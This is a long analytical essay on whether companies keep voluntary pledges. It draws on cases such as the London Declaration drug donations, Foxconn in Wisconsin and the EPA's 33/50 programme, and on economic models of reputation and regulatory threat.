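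Drug shipments got stuck in customs, and the timing of countries' demand forecasts often did not match the time factories needed for production. In 2012 the companies, WHO and several charities set up a forum to deal with such problems. They tried having the logistics firm DHL carry drugs from the manufacturer to the national warehouse, and later built a shared database of orders and shipments.

Most of this evidence comes from people involved in the scheme. The companies reported their own shipments, GlaxoSmithKline represented the industry in the group that coordinated the reports, and Bradley and colleagues include employees of all ten donor companies. But a false claim would have been risky because WHO and health ministries had their own records of what they received. The companies also kept giving as the pledge's deadline approached. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson extended their main donations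 to 2025, while Eisai and Merck KGaA agreed to continue until the disease each targets is no longer a public health problem.

### Letters of intent to invest in African farming

In May 2012, President Obama launched the New Alliance for Food Security and Nutrition around the Camp David summit of the G8 (the G7 plus Russia). African governments agreed to change their policies to attract investment in farming, donor countries promised money, and companies signed letters of intent describing their planned investments. Ravelo (2012), in *Food security initiative expects more than $3B private sector investment*, reported that 45 companies were taking part.

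A year later, the letters totaled more than $3.7 billion, according to The White House (2013). After two years, the White House reported that 180 companies had promised more than $10 billion and invested $1.1 billion of it. It also credited the scheme with nearly 37,000 jobs and with reaching 3 million small farmers through services, training or purchasing contracts.

By 2014, companies had invested about 11% of the total they had promised, or 30% of the total promised a year earlier. Neither percentage shows how many promises companies would eventually keep, because irrigation systems and processing plants take years to build and companies had promised most of the money within the previous year. But the fast-growing total of promises made the scheme look much larger than the investment behind it.

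Checking individual companies was harder. The UK government's *New Alliance LOI updates* covered each letter separately after the first year, but the entries were uneven. In Burkina Faso, one investor working with the Aga Khan Group reported spending about $400,000 in 2012 and reaching around 5,000 farmers. Ecobank had promised to lend $3.36 million to agriculture, and its update described a revised lending strategy and several hundred potential loans. Outsiders could not add up entries like these to check the $1.1 billion, because potential loans are not investments. They also could not tell which investments the companies would have made without the scheme.

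The New Alliance had official oversight. Feed the Future, the American government's food security programme, said the G8 had agreed to set up a Leadership Council to track the commitments and report to the G8 and the African Union. The UK government's *New Alliance Progress Report* (2013) called it "somewhat premature" to assess the overall impact after a year. The weakness was in the companies' letters of intent. These record plans, so a company that later decides not to invest has not clearly broken a promise.

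The scheme faded before anyone established whether companies had kept their pledges, and there appears to have been no final public count of what each invested. In *The New Alliance for Food Security and Nutrition in Africa*, a study for the European Parliament, De Schutter (2015) accepted the scheme's general aim but criticised its agreements with African governments for, among other things, omitting the need to move to sustainable farming. France withdrew in 2018.

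### Nutrition pledges that companies grade themselves

The Nutrition for Growth summits, including those in London in 2013, Tokyo in 2021 and Paris in 2025, invite governments, donors, charities and companies to pledge action against malnutrition. Some of the companies' pledges concern their own workforce, and the rest concern other things, such as their products.

Two weeks before the Tokyo summit, Devex's *Under half of Nutrition for Growth commitments were kept, report finds* (2021) summarised the latest results from the *Global Nutrition Report*, which tracks the pledges. Countries had reached or were on track for 42% of their financial goals, and were on track for 41% of their goals for improving people's nutrition. These widely quoted figures cover governments, so they don't show whether companies kept their pledges.

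The evidence on companies is weaker because the Global Nutrition Report relies on a survey in which participants report their own progress. The results of companies that do not reply are unknown, so any success rate depends on how those companies are counted, as with the expired climate targets.

Only 30 of the 198 organisations that had made commitments by 2022 were businesses, according to Vikaspedia's *Global Nutrition Report*, a summary on an Indian government information site. Some of the largest food companies were involved only through trade bodies. *How have global businesses pledged to transform nutrition and food systems?* (2022) examined six business groups and the pledges their members made around the Tokyo summit. One of the six was the Consumer Goods Forum, which also set one of the missed forest goals.

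For the Tokyo pledges, the organisers introduced a platform on which participants registered specific, measurable goals with deadlines. The Global Nutrition Report's *Progress Towards the Global Nutrition Targets* found that participants were more likely to report progress on such goals. Kirton and Rapson found that governments complied less with G20 promises that contained a date, but they measured compliance rather than reported progress. A precise goal is easier both to report on and to miss, so the two findings are compatible. The nutrition survey was again self-administered, so it shows more about reporting than about results. The pledges made in Paris are too recent to judge.

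More than 100 companies have promised close to $650 million under a smaller scheme, the Zero Hunger Private Sector Pledge, which began at the UN Food Systems Summit in 2021. Companies invested $440 million between 2021 and 2024, according to the scheme's release, *Private Sector Invests USD 440 Million*. Independent consultants verify pledges of more than $1 million, according to another version of the release, *Private Sector Invests USD 440 Million to Fight Hunger*, published by the nutrition foundation GAIN.

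The $440 million equals 68% of the $650 million originally pledged, but it may include some or all of the $151 million that four companies invested beyond their commitments. If it includes all of that, only $289 million, or 44%, went towards the original pledges. The latest review also covered only 16 companies, which may have accounted for most of the money but were a small share of the signatories.

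### The Responsibility Deal and the billion units

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal of 2011 was a government programme that did not come from a summit, but researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine studied it in unusual detail. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, argued that working with companies would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Every partner accepted five core commitments. One was to "foster a culture of responsible drinking", with no numerical target or deadline. Partners then chose from a list of more specific pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work.

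The researchers asked whether the promised actions were likely to work and whether companies would have taken them anyway. For example, in *Getting England to be more physically active*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence on the measures proposed in the deal's four physical activity pledges. They then read the signatories' published plans and progress reports to judge whether the deal had prompted anything new.

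Only about a quarter of the reported food actions looked new, and only some of those were likely to change what people ate. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018), Knai, Petticrew and colleagues tried to explain the deal's "lack of impact" in all four areas.

The researchers had to rely on documents because the deal did not require signatories to show what they had been doing before they joined. They could not see companies' internal decisions, so they may have missed cases where a company expanded an existing scheme because of the deal without saying so.

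The deal's best-known and most disputed number concerns alcohol. In 2012 drinks companies pledged to remove 1 billion units of alcohol (a unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol) from the British market by the end of 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. The Department of Health later reported that the market had shrunk by 1.3 billion units between 2011 and 2013, which would mean the companies had met the target two years early.

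Alcohol researchers at the University of Sheffield challenged that conclusion in the *BMJ* in 2015. They argued that the calculation could not separate what the companies had done because of the pledge from other changes in the market. In October 2011, for example, the government had given brewers another reason to sell weaker beer by raising the tax on strong beer and cutting it on weak beer. The Healthy Weight Commitment raised the same problem of cause and effect. Because the alcohol companies had promised to remove the units themselves, a fall caused by drinkers' changing habits would not show that they had kept their word.

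### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017, Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Apple's iPhones, announced at the White House that it would invest $10 billion in a Wisconsin factory for liquid-crystal screens. The project was to create as many as 13,000 jobs. President Trump, the state's governor and the company's chairman took part in the announcement.

Unlike the other promises, this one soon became a contract. Wisconsin's legislature passed a law allowing up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, $1.5 billion for creating jobs and $1.35 billion for capital investment (Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau, 2022). The state signed a 15-year agreement with Foxconn that November. The credits were refundable, so the state would pay Foxconn in cash for any amount above its tax bill. According to FOX6's *Details of new Foxconn, Wisconsin tax credit and jobs deal*, Foxconn had to hire and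 invest before receiving credits, and the state could recover them in some circumstances.

Foxconn never built the promised factory. In April 2021 the state and Foxconn agreed a much smaller deal, which PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn* (2021) attributed to the company's "massively diminished ambitions". FOX6's *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million* puts the new jobs target at 1,454, 89% below the original. Planned investment fell by 93%, to $672 million, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Foxconn qualifies for $8.6 million in Wisconsin tax credits* (2022). The maximum tax credits per promised job fell from about $219,000 to about $55,000.

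Foxconn received its first state credits under the new contract, which required at least 481 eligible employees at the end of 2020. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Report 22-2* (2022) confirmed that the state had verified 579, or 4% of the number announced at the White House. Foxconn had also invested $266 million in 2020. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the company qualified for just over $2 million in credits for jobs and nearly $27 million for investment. Without enough eligible employees, Foxconn would have received nothing, but most of the money rewarded spending on buildings and equipment. The next award was $8.6 million, and documents released in 2022 showed that Foxconn then employed 768 people.

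Tying the subsidies to results limited what the state lost when Foxconn failed to keep its promise. Governor Tony Evers said the new contract would save taxpayers $2.77 billion, the difference between the old and new maximum credits. This overstates the saving, because Foxconn could have claimed the full $2.85 billion only by creating the 13,000 jobs and investing the $10 billion. The more serious loss was in spending that did not depend on hiring, as state and local authorities had put hundreds of millions of dollars into roads and other infrastructure for the site. Including local incentives, the original subsidies came to more than $4 billion, according to WisPolitics' *Gov. Evers announces renegotiated Foxconn contract to save taxpayers $2.77 billion*.

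### The five cases compared

| Pledge | Countable? | Dated? | Reported? | New? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Declaration | Yes, in treatments | Mostly, to 2020 | Regular reports and scorecards | Partly, since most programmes already existed | Companies filled 90–100% of requests for each disease |
| New Alliance | Partly, in dollars of intended investment | Varied by letter | Totals and uneven company updates | Unclear | $1.1 billion of $10 billion after two years |
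| Nutrition for Growth (companies) | Varied, more often since 2021 | Varied, more often since 2021 | Self-reported survey | Unclear | Unclear |
| Responsibility Deal | Some pledges | Some pledges | Companies' own progress reports | Mostly not, for food | Little sign of impact |
| Foxconn | Yes, in jobs and dollars | Yes, by contract | State verification and audit | Yes | Promise cut by about 90% |

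Foxconn's promise was at least as easy to check as the drug companies' promises, but it required far more change. The drug companies mostly had to increase production of a product they already made and donated. Foxconn had to build a new kind of factory in a new place and find buyers for its screens. Five cases are too few to show that this difference was decisive, and the drug companies did increase their donations substantially. But a company is not necessarily likely to keep a pledge just because outsiders can easily check it, and when companies keep most of their pledges, it may be partly because they had to change so little.

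## Why would a firm keep a pledge that carries no penalty?

The usual explanation is that breaking even a costly pledge can hurt a firm more than keeping it, because a broken pledge may damage the firm's reputation or prompt regulation. The most closely studied test is 33/50, an American pollution programme of the 1990s. About three quarters of the firms with measurable pledges met them, but researchers disagree about whether the pledges caused the cuts in pollution.

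### A simple condition

As an illustration, suppose that a firm keeps its pledge when

C ≤ pL + dK

Here C is the cost of keeping the pledge, net of any savings or extra sales. The chance that outsiders notice a breach is p, and L is what the firm loses if they do. A breach also raises the chance of binding rules by d, and those rules would cost the firm K. The right-hand side is the expected cost of breaking the pledge.

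Suppose keeping the pledge costs the firm 100 (C). If the firm breaks it, there is a 0.2 chance (p) of exposure, which would cost 150 in lost reputation (L), and a 0.05 chance (d) of regulation, which would cost 800 (K). The expected cost of breaking the pledge is 0.2 × 150 + 0.05 × 800 = 30 + 40 = 70, so the firm saves money by breaking it. If better reporting raises p to 0.6, the expected cost rises to 130 and the firm keeps the pledge. If the government then rules out legislation, the expected cost falls to 90 and the firm breaks the pledge again, because the expected loss of reputation alone is less than the cost of keeping it.

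Better reporting may matter even more than this suggests, because officials also have to learn of a breach before they can respond to it. If d is 0.05 when outsiders notice one breach in five, it might be 0.15 when they notice three in five. The expected cost of a breach would then be 90 + 120 = 210.

The regulatory threat to each company weakens as more companies sign. Suppose the complete failure of a pledge would raise the chance of binding rules by 50 percentage points, and each of n signatories accounts for an equal share of that rise. Then d = 0.5/n, which is 0.05 for ten signatories but only 0.01 for fifty. With fifty signatories and p at 0.6, the expected cost of a breach is 98, slightly less than the 100 it costs to keep the pledge. But if all fifty break it for this reason, each faces an expected cost of 0.5 × 800 = 400 from regulation, four times the cost of keeping the pledge.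 This free riding can make a pledge fail even when every signatory wants it to succeed.

A rival's breach can also make the pledge more expensive to keep. If a competitor drops a costly safety test and sells its product sooner or more cheaply, the firm that keeps testing loses customers. In the example, a rise in C from 100 to 140 is enough to make the firm break the pledge too, which may raise costs for the remaining signatories.

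| Case | C | pL | dK | Expected cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, p = 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 70 | Breaks pledge |
| Better reporting, p = 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 40 | 130 | Keeps pledge |
| Better reporting, no regulatory threat | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 | Breaks pledge |
| Better reporting, fifty signatories | 100 | 90 | 8 | 98 | Breaks pledge |
| Better reporting, a rival defects | 140 | 90 | 40 | 130 | Breaks pledge |

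A joint pledge can survive some free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must reach a collective emissions target or face a tax. They found that some firms still have an incentive to take part. This could happen if a government acts only below a clear threshold. Suppose twenty companies sign and the government will legislate if fewer than twelve deliver. If exactly twelve are delivering, any one of them would trigger the law by stopping, so d is large for each of them. The other eight can free ride safely, which is unfair, but the pledge may still achieve its goal.

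### Pledges made under the threat of a law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli developed the economic theory of regulatory threat in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They treat a voluntary agreement as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter who may face legislation if they don't agree. Both sides can gain, because an agreement may give the polluter more flexibility and save the regulator administrative costs.

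Suppose a law would cost a firm 800 and has a 25% chance of passing. The firm should accept any agreement that removes the threat and costs less than 200. If the law has only a 5% chance of passing, that limit falls to 40. A weak threat therefore tends to produce a shallow pledge, which the firm may keep easily.

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, working with Steven Hackett, studied companies that act before any regulator makes an offer. Companies can forestall a law by making it less worthwhile for campaigners to fight for one. For example, campaigners might value a law that cuts pollution by 50 units at 50, and lobbying for it might cost them 30. If companies voluntarily cut 21 units, the law would add only 29, which is less than the cost of lobbying, so campaigners would no longer fight for it. The companies would then cut 21 units instead of 50. Campaigners would save the cost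 of lobbying, but the public would get less than half of the reduction that the law would have brought.

These theories are better at explaining why firms sign pledges than why they keep them. By the time a company misses its target, the politicians who threatened to legislate may have left office or turned to other problems. In that case the threat has almost no force, even if it was serious when they made it. For American AI developers in 2026, the force of the threat depends on whether Congress or the White House would respond to a broken promise with binding rules.

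The threat of regulation can even discourage a firm from keeping its pledge, because some companies want stricter rules. A firm that has already paid for cleaner technology may gain from a law that makes its competitors pay for it too. K is then negative for that firm, and the prospect of regulation gives it no reason to protect a voluntary scheme.

### Reputation as a club

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compare voluntary programmes to clubs. Members promise to behave better than the law requires, and in return they share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. A company might, for example, display a certificate that its customers recognise. The programme also has to limit free riding, because the reputation loses its value for everyone if too many members break their promises. Audits are meant to raise the chance that a firm is caught breaking its promise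 (p), and the power to expel a member raises what the firm loses if it is caught (L).

Reputation is worth more to a company that expects to deal with the same people again. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist whose product may be more or less harmful to the environment. The company has an incentive to choose low quality if it deals with its customers only once, but it may choose higher quality to build a reputation if it deals with them repeatedly.

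Publicity can lead companies to make promises. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named polluters before the 33/50 programme began. Firms it featured prominently immediately approached the government and pledged to improve.

Evidence that publicity makes companies keep their promises is weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their 2020 climate targets attracted little attention and no significant penalty from investors. Because the chance of being noticed and the resulting loss were apparently so small, reputation can hardly explain why most firms in the study met their targets. Many may have found the targets cheap to meet, or expected a worse reaction to failure than they would have received.

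### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program in February 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. Although 33/50 was not a summit pledge, its terms were just as loose. Companies could choose their own targets and baseline years, and faced no penalty for missing a target or leaving.

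The programme is useful to researchers because American factories already had to report their toxic releases each year to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers could therefore also track companies that had not signed, and signatories could not hide a failure by leaving figures out of a voluntary report. But the figures were companies' own estimates, and some changes in them reflected new estimation methods.

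The 1,294 companies that joined were only 13% of the 10,167 that the agency identified as eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of the releases in 1988. According to EPA (1999), 593 of the 779 firms with pledges that it could measure against 1988 met or exceeded them (76%). This is close to the 71% for American firms' 2020 climate targets. The successful firms cut their releases by 73% between 1988 and 1995. The other 186 cut theirs by 14%, all of it by 1990, before the programme began.

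The country as a whole reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

### How much of the fall came before the pledges?

The 1988 baseline gave companies credit for cuts made before the programme started, as early baselines did in the calorie and climate pledges. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that about 40% of the reduction up to 1992 came before the programme started. Companies that never joined made about 26% of the reduction, some of it also before the start. Participants' cuts in 1991 and 1992 made up 246 million of the 596 million pounds cut in total, so their pledges could explain at most 41% of the reduction.

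The share of the fall in releases that came before the pledges depends heavily on the choice of dates. Over the longer period from 1988 to 1995, only 28% of the fall came before 1991. But EPA did not send its first invitations until March 1991, and it wrote to most companies that July. Releases fell more in 1991 than in any other year. Counting all of 1991 as before the pledges raises the share to 58%, which is probably too high because some firms joined early enough to change their plans that year.

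Other policies also reduced releases. About a fifth of the fall from 1988 to 1995 came from one solvent, 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which damages the ozone layer. The United States was phasing it out under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and banned its production from 1996. The list included one other ozone-depleting chemical, but releases of the remaining 15 chemicals still fell by 50%.

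GAO also compared the 17 chemicals with others in the database. Between 1988 and 1992, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 40% and releases of the others by 34%, which suggests that much of the decline had little to do with the programme. EPA's comparison for 1990 to 1995 is more favourable to the programme, with a fall of 47% for the targeted chemicals and 25% for the rest. The programme may account for some of this difference, but the treaty and the coming air pollution rules could too.

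### Did joining make companies cut more?

Participants cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, and non-participants by 36%. But participants were typically larger companies and had chosen to join, so they might have cut more anyway. Economists have tried to correct for this, and their results conflict.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that the programme significantly reduced the chemical industry's releases, by an estimated 19% or slightly less. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. They estimated what made firms likely to join and used this to adjust for differences between participants and other firms. They estimated that the programme caused a reduction equal to more than 45% of participants' average releases in 1990, with most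 of the effect coming in 1992.

The 45% estimate is surprisingly large. In the same study, participants cut their releases by an average of 50% between 1991 and 1995 and non-participants by 34%, a gap of about 16 percentage points. These averages are calculated differently from the estimate, but the contrast suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment.

In 2007, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, who is not the Khanna of the 1999 study, found that the effect on firms disappeared when they accounted for changes over time that affected all companies. They then studied individual plants in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011). Their main sample covered 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies, but only 126 of these plants had made their own commitments. Between 1991 and 1995, the committed plants cut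 releases by 46% and the others by 43%. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found no effect of commitment.

EPA recognised a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. A plant could therefore benefit from the company's reputation without cutting its own pollution, which is the kind of free riding that club theory predicts. But comparing plants within participating companies cannot show that the companies' pledges had no effect, because a company that joined might have ordered cuts at all its plants, including those that made no commitment. Vidovic and Khanna also tried a larger sample that included the plants of companies outside the programme, and again found no reduction.

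By contrast, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster, although the effect was weaker with participation data for whole firms. Because capable researchers reached such different answers from much the same database, a modest effect is plausible but a very large one is doubtful.

### What the programme shows about regulatory threat

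Innes and Sam found that firms with more inspections or a recent enforcement action were more likely to join. A recent enforcement action raised the likelihood by about 12 percentage points. After joining, participants were inspected about 26% less often by 1995 than they otherwise would have been, and were 44% less likely to face enforcement action. EPA had denied offering any such reward and described participation as "enforcement neutral".

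This is good evidence that companies signed partly to improve their relations with regulators. But the reward was lighter inspection under existing law, so it is not part of dK, which concerns the chance of a new law. It benefits only the firm that receives it, so it does not shrink as more companies sign. In the condition above, it is best treated as a reduction in C. Innes and Sam compared participants with non-participants, but did not test whether firms that missed their targets lost the favourable treatment. If those firms kept it, companies had a reason to join but no extra reason to meet their targets.

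The evidence that firms join to forestall new laws is mixed. Innes and Sam found that firms were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's theory, because campaigners in those states are better placed to win stricter rules. But Vidovic and Khanna report that an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study found the reverse for individual plants.

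The industry certainly faced a large regulatory threat. GAO noted that the chemicals EPA chose for its 33/50 program were due for regulation under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Companies that cut their emissions significantly before EPA proposed the new standards could get extra time to comply. But Congress had already passed the amendments, so a company that broke its 33/50 pledge would probably have done little to make the rules more likely.

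Upcoming rules also give companies that never signed a reason to change. These rules may explain part of the 36% cut by non-participants, but comparing participants with non-participants cannot reveal an influence that both groups share. Shimshack and Ward (2007) found that many plants already within their legal pollution limits cut discharges further when regulators fined other plants. A credible regulator can therefore change the conduct of many firms, including ones it has not punished, so some of the improvement that follows a pledge may be due to the regulator rather than the pledge.

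### Convictions, staff and habit

Managers may keep a promise because they believe in its purpose or think it wrong to break their word. Merck & Co. began donating its drug for river blindness in 1987, 25 years before the London Declaration, so the pledge cannot have been why the company started. Roy Vagelos, a doctor who was then its chief executive, championed the donation. Donating the drug also improved Merck's reputation, so it is hard to tell how much conviction mattered.

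Employees can also press a firm to keep its pledge. In September 2019, Amazon pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, one day before workers planned to walk out over its climate record. The timing suggests that staff pressure affected the announcement, although Amazon must have prepared the pledge earlier. Employees may also notice a breach more readily than outsiders, and a company that needs scarce specialists has more to lose if they leave.

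Conviction and staff pressure are easy to add to the condition as a further benefit, M, so that the firm keeps its pledge when C ≤ pL + dK + M. In the starting case, an M of 30 would be enough. But nobody can observe M directly, and an analyst who is free to choose its value can explain any decision afterwards. A better test is whether firms change their behavior when outside pressures change but their managers stay the same. The American banks' exit from their climate alliance around the change of presidency suggests that political and legal pressure mattered more to them than conviction, although conviction or existing plans may explain why some kept their 2030 targets.

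A firm could keep a pledge out of habit after the original incentive has faded. To join 33/50, a company had to file a plan for reducing its releases, and Innes and Sam argue that preparing the plan could lead to new management practices and environmental audits. Once a firm has trained its staff and changed its equipment, continuing may cost less than going back. In *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work*, Sam, Innes and Khanna examined whether joining a programme and adopting such practices reinforce each other.

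Releases of the targeted chemicals kept falling after the programme ended, by 11% between 1995 and 1996 (about 9% without the two ozone-depleting chemicals), while releases of other chemicals barely changed. Routines that firms had learned in the programme are unlikely to be the main explanation, because participants cut their releases by 10% that year and non-participants by 11%.

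## Does it matter who writes and who signs the pledge?

Companies often help to write the pledges they sign, as Meta reportedly did with the White House accord on AI of September 2026. This may make them more likely to keep a pledge, either because they know what they can deliver or because they chose something easy. The most direct evidence comes from an American climate programme of the 1990s. Power companies that helped design it cut their emissions more than companies outside it, while companies that joined later did not. But the early joiners differed from the others before they signed, so helping to design the programme may not be why they cut more.

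### When a high score means an easy promise

By the mid-1990s, many scholars had concluded that countries generally comply with treaties even with little enforcement. They blamed most failures on vague wording, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody could control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. Countries choose which treaties to make and rarely spend much time negotiating one they expect to break.

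Downs and his co-authors imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals play about as accurately as those with a full schedule. But the orchestras that lost rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so the count means little unless she knows how hard the pieces were. In treaties and pledges, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, or how much the text requires signatories to change their plans.

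Deeper agreements are harder to enforce, as a simple model of trade shows. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other can punish it by returning to high tariffs for a time. In an example from Downs and colleagues, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

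Some treaties fit this account. An interim arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the Americans were not building any. When countries later agreed on much deeper trade rules, they also made it easier to retaliate against violations. But other arms agreements required large cuts and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened without those agreements. This is a fair point, but it also makes their own theory harder to test, because measuring an agreement's depth always requires estimating what countries would have done without it.

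The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose ten firms promise to go on doing what they already do. All ten keep the promise, so compliance is 100%, but nothing changes. Another ten firms each promise to cut pollution by 20 units more than they had planned. Four do so, and the other six make no extra cuts. Compliance is 40%, but the average extra cut is 8 units per firm (4 × 20 ÷ 10). If the other six had each cut an extra 10 units, the average would have been 14, and compliance would still have been 40%.

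England's pledge on trans fats was close to the first case. A deeper pledge has a higher cost C in the condition for keeping a pledge, C ≤ pL + dK, so it needs closer scrutiny or a stronger threat of regulation. But companies do not always break demanding promises more often, as the 2020 climate targets showed. This may be because firms choose targets to suit their abilities, so those with harder targets were better able to meet them.

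### Do companies keep promises they wrote themselves?

If pledges fail because they are vague or impossible, companies should help write them. A manufacturer knows what its factories can do and how long a change would take, and it can point out terms that would confuse the people carrying them out. In *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2002) add that firms and regulators who work together may find solutions that neither would have found alone.

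Companies may also feel bound by a text they helped to write. In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law, Good Governance*, Zaelke and Higdon (2006) distinguish two theories of compliance. Under the "logic of consequences", a firm weighs what it would gain and lose by complying, while under the "logic of appropriateness", it does what it thinks a firm in its position ought to do. Zaelke and Higdon argue that policies can improve compliance most by using both. Helping to write a pledge could strengthen a firm's sense of obligation, and would make it harder for the firm to claim later that it misunderstood the wording.

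But a company that knows which targets are feasible also knows which are easy. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes how Germany's main industry associations agreed in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. The companies knew better than the government how cheaply they could make the cut. The 1990 baseline also included many East German factories that had since closed.

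Companies have kept some of the promises they wrote themselves and broken others. The drug companies in the London Declaration delivered the donations they had pledged, while the Consumer Goods Forum missed its own forest goal. Knowing their own business may have helped the drug companies more than it helped the Forum's members, because the drug companies controlled what they had promised.

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested whether people cooperate more when they set their own targets. Participants could pledge an emissions target, which took effect if a majority approved it. In some versions of the experiment, people who broke their pledges lost money. As the title reports, the agreements did not reduce emissions, which counts against the idea that people will cut emissions simply because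 they chose the target. But the experiment varied pledges, penalties and peer evaluation, not who wrote the pledge, and its participants represented countries rather than companies.

### Business advice to the G20

The B20, a business forum, has sent recommendations to G20 leaders since the 2010 Toronto summit. The draft report *From Toronto to Saint Petersburg* (2013), by the G20-B20 Dialogue Efficiency Task Force, traced what happened to 262 recommendations made for the first four summits with a B20 meeting. The B20 asked for the study, and researchers from Moscow's Higher School of Economics and the University of Toronto carried it out.

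G20 leaders turned 93 of the recommendations (35.5%) into commitments or instructions to international bodies. They discussed another 64 without agreeing to act, and did not address the remaining 105. The share they took up ranged from 64% for financial regulation to none of the 20 recommendations on technology and innovation.

Even the 35.5% may overstate businesses' influence. The researchers found that some B20 recommendations, such as those on the international monetary system, repeated items already on the G20's agenda. Leaders also tended to adopt general proposals more readily than specific ones. A business group could therefore raise its score by asking governments for something vague that they already intended to do, just as a company can raise its compliance rate by making a shallow pledge.

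The researchers then checked whether governments had kept eight commitments from the 2012 summit in Los Cabos that related to the B20's priorities. The average score was 61% by the Toronto method. Scores ranged from 97.5% for helping young people move from school to work to 15% for denying entry to corrupt officials. The two previous summits had scored 75% and 76.5% on a more general set of commitments. The researchers suggested that governments did worse on the business-related commitments because these were more specific and because the monitoring period was shorter.

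These figures measure business influence on governments and governments' own compliance. They do not show whether companies keep their promises, and the task force noted that "neither G20 nor B20 are assessed" by its count of recommendations. Nobody appears to have scored the companies, which would be hard because the B20 mostly recommended actions for governments. On food security, the researchers suggested that the B20 also make its own commitments, which outsiders could then have checked.

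### The Apparel Industry Partnership

In the mid-1990s, Americans learned that workers were making clothes for well-known brands in sweatshops, factories with very low pay and poor conditions. In August 1996, President Clinton brought business leaders, including Phil Knight of Nike, and union leaders to the White House (The White House, *Remarks by the President in Apparel Industry Partnership Statement*, 1996). They formed the Apparel Industry Partnership to agree on factory standards and a way to check compliance. The members included ten clothing and footwear companies, two unions, and several human rights, consumer and religious groups.

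Because competing companies would be agreeing on common standards, the partnership asked the government whether the plan might break competition law. In October 1996 the Department of Justice said it would not challenge the effort. This early clearance removed a legal risk of the kind that later put pressure on American banks to leave their climate alliance.

The members presented a code of conduct and principles for monitoring in April 1997. The code set a minimum age for workers, generally limited the working week to 60 hours, and required companies to pay at least the local minimum wage or the usual industry wage. Clinton praised the members in his *Remarks on the Apparel Industry Partnership* (1997) and thanked Jay Mazur of UNITE, the main American clothing workers' union. But the partnership still had to decide how to enforce the code.

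Formal talks stalled in the spring of 1998. Nine of the partnership's 18 members then settled the remaining terms informally, without the union UNITE or the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a religious group, according to United Methodist News Service's *Partnership agreement falters on wage issue* (1998). When the nine announced their agreement in November, Clinton applauded unions, among other groups, in his *Statement on the Agreement on Fighting Sweatshop Practices* (1998). UNITE left the partnership the next day. The other union in the partnership, which represented department store workers, also rejected the agreement that week, as did the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

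The unions wanted a living wage that would meet a family's basic needs, rather than a legal minimum that might be far lower. They also objected that companies could keep manufacturing in countries that repressed unions, such as China and Indonesia, as Greenhouse (1998) reported in *Two more unions reject agreement*. The unions thought inspections would be too rare, because independent monitors would visit only 10% of a company's factories each year under the agreement. The company would select those factories and would choose and pay the monitors.

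Roberta Karp, a Liz Claiborne lawyer who co-chaired the partnership, replied that the unions had approved the code and the monitoring principles and that the agreement was still "an enormous step forward". Some critics saw value in it. Lenore Miller of the department store workers' union called it the best agreement of its kind she had seen and said her union might join later. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998), a campaign group, endorsed it after a very close vote. Most of its board wanted someone to speak for workers inside the new Fair Labor Association, which would oversee the monitoring.

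The unions influenced the code but could not stop others from settling the terms without them. Their earlier work also gave the companies a way to defend the final agreement after the unions rejected it. A list of the groups that took part in drafting can therefore mislead readers unless it also shows which groups accepted the final text.

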